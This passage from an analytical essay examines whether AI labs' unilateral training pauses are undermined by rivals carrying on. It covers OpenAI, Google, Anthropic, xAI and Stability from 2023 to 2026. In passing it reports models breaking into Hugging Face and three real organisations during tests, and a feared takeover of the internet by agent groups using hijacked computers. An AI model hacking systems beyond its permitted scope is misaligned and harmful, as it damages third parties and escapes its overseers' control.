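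OpenAI's summer pause may also have covered less of the training process than FLI's would have. OpenAI described it as a halt in RL, and when it restarted in October, it said it had resumed RL and internal use. It did not describe a halt in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it may have kept building models to train later with RL. Pre-training used nearly all the training compute when FLI wrote its letter, and the large pre-training runs would have been the first thing to stop in FLI's pause.

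OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says that the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases. If rivals do not adopt similar safeguards, this disadvantage will grow for as long as OpenAI keeps them. That would test the replaceability objection better than the September pause did, but the effect would be harder to measure.

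The halts are evidence against a strong version of the second premise, that every developer will carry on regardless. OpenAI stopped on its own while Anthropic and Google were releasing models, because it had found the kind of problem Altman had told senators to expect. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

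Pachocki added that broader interventions were necessary. According to The Next Web, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants governments to make international coordination a priority. OpenAI has accepted delays of days and weeks on its own, but it has not yet had to decide whether to stay paused while a rival trains and releases a better model.

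## Google and Anthropic: the laboratories close behind

If OpenAI had stopped alone in March 2023, Google and Anthropic were the developers most likely to take its place. Google had more money and computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-4. Anthropic, a two-year-old company founded by former OpenAI employees, presented itself as the more cautious laboratory. Neither paused in 2023. Google almost certainly spent part of the six months training a model larger than GPT-4. Anthropic trained smaller models and then promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It weakened that promise in 2026 because of its rivals.

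### Pichai's answer

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, discussed FLI's letter on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork on 31 March 2023. He saw merit in the concern behind it but did not agree with all of its details, according to *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. Mollman (2023) reported that he would not commit to a pause. When a host suggested he could simply email his engineers, Pichai asked what that would achieve if others did not do the same. He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

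Pichai was relying on the objection's second premise, that the others would continue. He did not claim that the world would be worse off if they took the lead. His answer leaves open whether Google would have joined a pause that bound everyone, so it fits the assurance game, in which a laboratory stops once it trusts the others to stop. But a chief executive who never intended to pause could have given the same answer.

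Google would have gained something from a pause that everyone observed. It had opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public ten days earlier, and Pichai compared it to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. FLI's ceiling would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 while Google caught up, but Google planned to go beyond that level.

The three DeepMind scientists who signed the letter, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all worked on AI safety, and Krakovna had co-founded FLI. Some people inside Google therefore wanted a pause, but the three scientists did not speak for the company.

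### Whether Google trained Gemini during the six months

On 20 April, four weeks after the date on the letter, Pichai announced that Google would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. He wrote that this would significantly accelerate the company's progress. The merged group's first big project was a series of models that could handle text, images and sound.

| Date | What Google did |
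|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Opened Bard to the public |
| 20 April 2023 | Announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain |
| 10 May 2023 | Released PaLM 2 and said that Gemini was in training |
| 6 December 2023 | Announced Gemini and put the mid-sized version, Gemini Pro, into Bard |
| 8 February 2024 | Released the largest version, Gemini Ultra |

The pause would probably have allowed PaLM 2. CNBC reported the model's size and how much text Google trained it on, and those figures imply about a third of the training compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

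At least some of Gemini's training, by contrast, took place between 22 March and 22 September. Google said on 10 May that the model was still in training, and in June Demis Hassabis, who ran the merged group, told Wired that development would take a number of months. In mid-September The Information reported that Google had given a few companies an early version, though not the largest one.

Google has not published the dates of the training run that produced Gemini Ultra, the only version likely to have exceeded FLI's ceiling. Google is much more likely to have been training Ultra during the summer than to have started after 22 September, which would have left less than eleven weeks to train, test and announce its largest model. Epoch estimates that Ultra used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4, so a summer run would have broken the pause even if it had not passed GPT-4's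 total by September.

Google is thus the best evidence for the second premise. It was a well-funded rival that was training a larger model at the time, and its chief executive had said he would not stop alone.

Google's record gives less support to the third premise, that the others would reach or pass the frontier as a result. Gemini Ultra was roughly level with GPT-4 when Google announced it. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it scored 90.0% against GPT-4's 87.3% when both models could reason through each question many times. When they answered directly after seeing five examples, it scored 83.7% against GPT-4's 86.4%. Google announced these results 75 days after a six-month pause would have ended, and customers had to wait another two months to use the model.

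If OpenAI had paused until September, it might still have struggled to stay ahead that winter, because a new training run would have needed months to produce anything. Google caught up that winter even though OpenAI had never agreed to pause.

### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply to the letter at the time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign it. In May he, Hassabis and Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but not for a halt to development.

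In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

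This is a good argument about using the six months for research on making models safe. FLI also wanted governments to set up regulators and ways of tracking computing power, neither of which required a more dangerous model to study. Amodei's own plan depends on outside inspectors and tools for checking what other countries are doing, and people could have started on both in 2023.

Anthropic had already tried holding back a model. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published two weeks before FLI's letter, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The episode supports the claim that others carry on when one laboratory holds back,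 but Anthropic had delayed a release, not training, and nobody had asked OpenAI to do the same.

By April 2023 Anthropic was planning to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available, according to a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained. In the document, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to pause, because it may never catch up. The prediction has not held up, since the leading American laboratories were still overtaking one another in late 2026.

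The planned training run also shows how hard FLI's limit would have been to apply. Anthropic expected to need on the order of 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A model that Anthropic intended to be far more powerful than GPT-4 might therefore have stayed below a limit based on GPT-4's training compute.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude 2, on 11 July. It scored 78.5% on MMLU, well below GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed it. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first Claude model to surpass GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. Its training data ran to August 2023, so Anthropic must have done some of the training after that. Anthropic may therefore have trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for most of the six months, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the company was still raising the money for a larger run.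 It raised $450 million in May, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion on 25 September.

### A promise with a condition instead of a date

On 19 September 2023, three days before FLI's six months would have ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, and placed Anthropic's existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed a limited ability to act autonomously.

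Each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to test its models during training each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were.

Unlike FLI's pause, Anthropic's would begin only when tests found a dangerous ability, and would last until the safeguards were ready. The work needed to end the pause is defined in advance, which answers the critics who asked what would be different after six months. This also rewards a company for doing that work quickly.

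But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could revise the policy. The condition also gives up the main advantage of a shared date, which is that all the laboratories stop together. Laboratories reach a dangerous level at different times, so the first to do so has to stop while its rivals continue. A conditional promise by one company is therefore a promise to pause alone, unless the others adopt the same conditions and stop when told of the danger.

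Anthropic made some allowance for this from the beginning. In its 2023 policy, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. The October 2024 revision went further, stating that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the replaceability objection. Anthropic added that if it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

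### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not followed with rules of their own, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for the highest levels, such as security against the best-resourced states, were more than one company could achieve alone. Anthropic now separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models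 and a public plan for reducing them.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Chris Painter of METR reviewed a draft. He told TIME that he welcomed the greater openness but worried that removing the fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually without ever reaching a point that forced the company to act.

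Anthropic's argument depends on the fourth premise, that the world would be worse off with less careful developers in the lead, and on its claim to be more careful than they are. The argument is more persuasive against a long halt than a short one, because a laboratory that stops for two months to fix its security does not permanently give the lead to others.

The new rule also has a problem if other companies copy it. If every laboratory pauses only when it has a significant lead, and the leading laboratories are a few months apart, none of them will pause. The old promise at least gave rivals a reason to believe that Anthropic would stop.

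Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training within six months.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei, worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines.

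They asked for much less than FLI had. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) gives the text of their statement, in which they urge the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary. They set no date and did not ask any laboratory to stop.

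This makes it easier to defend against the replaceability objection, because nobody loses ground by developing a way to check on rivals. It was also easier for companies to support. OpenAI issued its own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believed that the world would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future", and it hoped to contribute to work on the tools, which the American government would lead. That wording echoes Altman's post of February 2023, which FLI had quoted in its letter. Google and Meta had staff on the list, but employees' signatures do not commit their employers to slowing down.

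### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces and computer systems in which a model practises tasks.

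This interruption was narrower than the pause FLI proposed, since it covered only the riskier environments. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Still, two frontier laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, interrupted training that summer without an agreement from their rivals.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

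Amodei proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from halting training or technical progress. Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He set out three steps:

- Each laboratory gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. The government would have to help because of antitrust law.
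- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step provides a way to check, which FLI's letter lacked. An evaluator inside a laboratory could see a large training run that no outsider would notice.

The leaders of several rival laboratories supported the plan within days. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Amodei (2026) described this kind of influence as a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

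If he is right, rivals can copy a careful laboratory as well as replace it, a possibility missing from the objection. OpenAI's promise about evaluators is an example. However, admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run, so the promise does not show that rivals would copy a pause.

### Amodei's answer on China

Amodei accepts the objection as it applies to China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He told CBS News that the possibility that China would not slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

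*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains his answer, which is that democracies could slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese developers. Meanwhile, the United States would restrict exports of advanced chips, protect its models from theft and stop Chinese companies from training on those models' output.

Let *L* be the lead in months, *T* the length of the slowdown in months, and *s* the leader's speed during it as a fraction of normal. If the follower continues at the frontier's normal speed, the slowdown uses up (1 − *s*) × *T* months of the lead. To avoid falling behind, the leader must keep this at or below *L*. With a six-month lead, American laboratories could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year.

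Amodei wants more time than the American lead over China allows. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and the American government's test of GLM-5.2 found a gap of six months. The lead would therefore provide at most one year, the bottom of his range. To get more, he needs to slow China down or persuade it to slow itself, which is why the essay calls for both export controls and cooperation.

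The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises this combination because it would require the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible in the short run, since fewer chips for China would mean a longer *L*, but they conflict when the United States wants an agreement. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global work on AI governance.

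The same article explains the difficulty using a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and FLI, of a race between a leader and a laggard. The results depend on the gap between them, the value of winning, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both sides may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard hurries to catch up. In the last case, according to the article, the laggard stops hurrying when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That favours Amodei's proposal to share information about incidents with Beijing. The article says he gave this proposal one sentence and chips three paragraphs.

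Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, for which he cited the American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would solve this problem in California, but China would also have to admit them or accept some other form of inspection.

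Some American critics thought the plan conceded too much to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with President Trump that winning the AI race is what matters. Bauschard made nearly the opposite complaint. He accepted that the United States could not simply stop, but wrote that Amodei had not explained what China would be leading in, by how much, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also pointed out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. This resembles Tegmark's "suicide race" argument. Amodei partly answers this when he warns that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control, which would endanger other countries too.

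Other critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would benefit if its competitors stayed behind it. This conflict of interest is a reason for governments to set the limits, as Amodei also wanted, but it does not make the limits a bad idea.

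### The six-week delay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. This resembles FLI's pause more than anything else the company has done, because pre-training is the kind of large run that FLI wanted to stop. No incident forced the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company had also moved more than 100 employees from building more capable models to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security flaws.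 It was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

| Pause | What starts it | When it ends | Condition about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, 2023 | A date | After at least six months | All key developers pause too |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | A model more dangerous than the safeguards allow | When the safeguards are ready | None, except in an emergency |
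| Anthropic's 2026 policy | A serious risk of catastrophe | No fixed time | Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | The company's own decision | January 2027, or later if it is not satisfied | None |

Anthropic delayed the run even though it had no secure lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore did more than its February policy seems to require. That weakens Kaplan's argument that unilateral restraint makes no sense, at least for delays lasting weeks.

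Rivals still seem to have limited how cautious Anthropic would be. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that the company's own wait is far shorter. Anthropic can consistently accept a stricter rule if competitors have to follow it too, and the gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much caution it thinks it cannot exercise alone.

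Some people wanted much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's legislative proposals and agreed that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But he thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, and that its example was still woefully inadequate. He thought the company only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

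Google did not announce a similar delay. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, even though Hassabis had supported Amodei's first essay. Those releases came before Anthropic disclosed its delay, so they were not a response to it. If Anthropic loses its place because of the delay, that should become clear in 2027, when both companies release the models they trained over the winter.

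## Musk and Mostaque: signatories who went on building models

Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque signed FLI's letter, and their companies then released language models. Neither company seems to have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months, so neither man broke the pause he had asked for. A lawyer for OpenAI has questioned Musk under oath about the apparent hypocrisy. Google and Anthropic also kept training models, but they had never backed the pause.

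### Musk and xAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He had warned about AI for years, and in 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for safety research. On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, he incorporated X.AI in Nevada. The Wall Street Journal reported the filing in April. The same week, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train language models, for an AI project at Twitter.

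That many chips could have broken the pause. Ten thousand of Nvidia's A100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would have taken about six months to do the computation that Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-4. The same number of newer H100s would have taken about two months. But Musk first had to receive the chips, and he needed engineers, data and software to use them.

Musk announced the company, now called xAI, on 12 July. In a live discussion on Twitter at the time, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it. Less than four months after the letter, a prominent signatory was making its critics' argument. He accepted the objection's second premise, that the others would continue, and concluded that he should compete with them.

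xAI introduced its chatbot, Grok, in early November, after what it described as two months of training. The model behind it, Grok-1, scored 73% on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4%. When xAI published the model's weights in March 2024, it said that it had finished pre-training the model the previous October. Some of that work therefore probably fell within the six months, but on a model well below FLI's ceiling.

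### Musk's explanations under oath

Musk explained his signature in a September 2025 deposition for a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. He said he had signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and he wanted to urge caution, according to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026). He denied that he had signed because he had just incorporated a competitor.

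When the case went to trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *The Verge*'s trial notes, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The notes have Musk signing shortly before he incorporated the company, but the Nevada filing suggests he signed afterward, because the letter names GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after he incorporated X.AI.

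His reply does not explain the omission. A non-binding letter works only by persuading people, and readers might have found his signature less persuasive if they had known he was starting a rival to OpenAI. A pause would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 while xAI hired staff and built its first models. Musk may have wanted both caution and time to catch up, and his testimony cannot show how much each mattered to him.

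Savitt also asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said that it "creates some safety risk". He agreed that the same was true of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told his lawyers that, despite the risks, their client was creating a company "in the exact same space". AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution* (2026) reports that she then told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial.

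In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict did not settle why he had signed the letter.

Musk's decision to compete makes the world safer only if xAI is more careful than the companies it might displace, and his record gives little reason to think it is. He has argued that xAI is more careful, saying in his deposition that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok but that people apparently had because of ChatGPT, a reference to lawsuits against OpenAI. But in January 2026, Grok generated many nude images of people who had not consented, some of them reportedly minors. The Indian Express notes that the European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations, and some governments banned the chatbot.

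### Mostaque and Stability AI

Mostaque ran Stability AI, a London company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Unlike Musk, he was already publicly in the AI business when he signed. He said at the time that he did not agree with everything in the letter or think a six-month pause was the best idea, but he hoped the letter would start a discussion.

On 19 April 2023, four weeks after the date on the letter, Stability released its first StableLM language models, with three billion and seven billion parameters. The company said larger ones, with up to 65 billion, would follow. In July it released two more capable models, FreeWilly1 and FreeWilly2, made by further training Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2. Stability continued to publish small language models of its own that autumn and winter. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI.

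Stability was doing what FLI's FAQ allowed. Its own models were tiny compared with frontier models, and it made its best language model of 2023 by adapting one that Meta had already trained.

### Whether either company broke the pause

The table compares GPT-4 with the main language models that the two companies trained in 2023. The figures are approximate because they depend on outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

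| Model | Developer | Made public | Training compute, as a share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Alpha 7B | Stability AI | 19 April 2023 | Less than 1% |
| FreeWilly2 | Stability AI, from Meta's Llama 2 | 21 July 2023 | A few percent, nearly all of it Meta's |
| Grok-0, a prototype | xAI | Described in November 2023 | About 2% |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November 2023 | About 15% |

Neither company has published a full list of its training runs, but a secret run above the threshold is unlikely. A successful run should have led to a better product within months, and neither company had such a product. xAI's first model to beat GPT-4's published MMLU score seems to have been Grok-2, in August 2024, almost a year after the six-month pause would have ended.

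Musk can still be criticized, more mildly, for joining the "out-of-control race" within months of the letter that condemned it. He could answer that FLI had asked only the developers at the front to stop. But he kept going when xAI reached the level of GPT-4, although nobody had yet written the shared safety protocols that FLI wanted in place before anyone went further.

Musk's company also shows a problem with any ceiling. Newcomers can build towards the limit while the leaders wait, so a pause may end with more developers at the frontier than when it began, and all of them would have to agree to any extension. But even with Musk's wealth, the company took 17 months from incorporation to pass GPT-4. This is evidence against the third premise, that others would reach or pass the frontier, at least for a six-month pause.

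### Why other signatories signed

Musk's attitude to the letter was less unusual than it seems. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed and found that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause.

The two wrote the study for a course at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early ones connected to MIT, and asked for a half-hour conversation or, from people without the time, a completed questionnaire. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Participants came from five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

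Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed anyway because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted somebody to say so in public. Many hoped to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposals for regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

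Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A chief executive who wanted to delay a model could point to the letter when investors complained. This would help even a company that acted alone, whereas FLI's reply about competitive pressure depended on all the laboratories committing together. Reiner believed companies had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know. OpenAI does not seem to be an example, since Altman said it had no plans to train GPT-5 soon anyway.

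Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who had signed the letter, said a pause was unlikely because the companies, though not interested in destroying the world, feared a winner-take-all competition and did not trust one another to stop. This was also the critics' second premise. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, also blamed competition, and he expected it between countries too. He thought the country with the most powerful AI would gain a military advantage, "and that creates an arms race".

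### The charge of naivety

Most of the signatories in the study had considered that others would carry on, although critics who raised this objection often implied that they had not. They disagreed with the critics about what to do, and many wanted laws because they did not expect companies to stop by themselves.

The study is weak evidence about signatories in general. It has not been peer-reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. They sought out only signatories, so the study cannot show how well the signatories' views matched those of other experts. Of the people they quote, only Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice president, had not signed.

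Another problem is that most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after Pichai had declined to commit to a pause and Altman had dismissed the letter. People who had hoped for a pause in March might have remembered themselves as more realistic than they were. But their explanations are detailed, and several criticised the letter itself, which they had little reason to do if they only wanted to look shrewd.

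Even if the signatories were not naive, their proposal could still have been unworkable. They had already considered the objection, but this did not weaken it, because it concerns what laboratories and countries would do. Their realism also exposed a problem with using the letter to build trust, since nothing in it suggested that its supporters thought a pause unlikely. A laboratory deciding whether to stop needed to believe that the others would stop too, and signatures from people who did not expect anyone to stop offered little reassurance.

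The number of signatures is also a poor measure of support for the pause, because signatories with opposing views count equally towards it. James Koppel, who studied software quality, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Perilli, who also signed, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

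A large majority of the signatories in the study did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about false information, lost jobs and power concentrated in a few companies. A race for market share can make all of these worse whichever company wins, so these signatories had less reason to care which company was ahead.

### Tegmark and FLI look back

By September 2023, six months had passed without a pause, and Max Tegmark was describing the problem much as Kuipers had. He told the Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted to pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", and that no company could pause alone.

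Nobody can check what executives told Tegmark in private. Altman and Amodei have both criticised the proposal in public, but Tegmark may have spoken to others, or these two may have been franker with him.

In his interview with Albergotti, published the day the six months would have ended, Tegmark compared the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff in fog, with money just beyond the edge. He said many of them believe that whoever arrives first will be powerful enough to stop all the others. A developer that believes this has a strong reason not to pause.

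He wanted the government to change the rules for everyone, and proposed an "FDA for AI", named after the American agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to convince experts that a system was safe before going ahead with it. Like a national moratorium, this would bind every company in the country, but each delay would last only until the company had produced evidence of safety.

Tegmark called the problem of competition with China "overhyped", and said technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He expected each government to restrain its own companies first, out of self-interest, and then to negotiate with the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. He suggested starting with large clusters of chips, which use so much power that they are visible from space, although a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing.

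Tegmark was satisfied with the letter's results, crediting it with prompting Senate hearings and making politicians comfortable asking about the risks. In FLI's review a year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre said it had started a global debate. The letter made a pause easier to discuss, but the Senate hearings also gave critics like Rounds a chance to argue against one.

### From a pause to a prohibition

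On 22 October 2025, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably.

| | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
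|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Who would impose it | Laboratories, or governments if they did not act quickly | The statement names nobody, but a prohibition implies governments |
| How to measure the limit | Training compute, proposed in the FAQ | No measure |

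The new request deals better with the fourth premise, that the world would be worse off with other developers in front. Tegmark's "suicide race" argument is much stronger when the prize is a superintelligence that nobody can control than when it is a model slightly better than GPT-4, which someone could reasonably prefer an American company to have first. The argument still fails to persuade people who expect the winner to stay in control, and they are probably the most determined to win.

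A prohibition on superintelligence would also require less of the leaders at the start. The 2023 pause would have required OpenAI to stop at the level it had already reached. Under a narrow reading of the prohibition, companies could continue to sell and improve their products until they approached superintelligence. A company or country that agreed early would therefore not immediately give up its lead. But several companies say that superintelligence is their goal. If "development" covers all the research that leads there, they would have to stop much of their work immediately, and they would again fear losing their lead.

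On the third premise, FLI has given up its best argument, that six months was too short for others to catch up. If a prohibition has no end date and the leaders wait just below its limit, their rivals will eventually reach that limit too, and any of them could then be the first to cross it. The prohibition would have to cover all of them, and any new ones, for as long as it lasted.

The first two premises, that only some developers would be bound and that the others would continue, depend on how many governments adopt the ban and how well they enforce it. The statement contains no plan for a treaty or inspections. FLI's 2023 brief did suggest some ways to monitor large training runs, and governments could reuse those, but they would also need to decide which runs to forbid.

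That is harder than it was with GPT-4. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeds a compute limit, but there is no agreed test for whether an unfinished model will outperform all humans, and a company can always argue that its next model will fall short. An enforceable prohibition would need a limit some way below superintelligence, based on computing power or specific dangerous abilities. Choosing that limit would reopen the 2023 dispute, because the developers closest to it would again have to stop while others caught up.

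## How fast a follower catches a leader that has paused

Whether others reach or pass the frontier during a pause depends on how quickly they close the gap. A follower that learns mostly from the leader slows down as it gets closer, so catching up may take twice as long as its lag. A follower with its own ideas and as many chips as the leader may catch up in less time than its lag. FLI's answer that six months was too short for others to catch up was easier to defend in 2023 because few developers could train a model as large as GPT-4.

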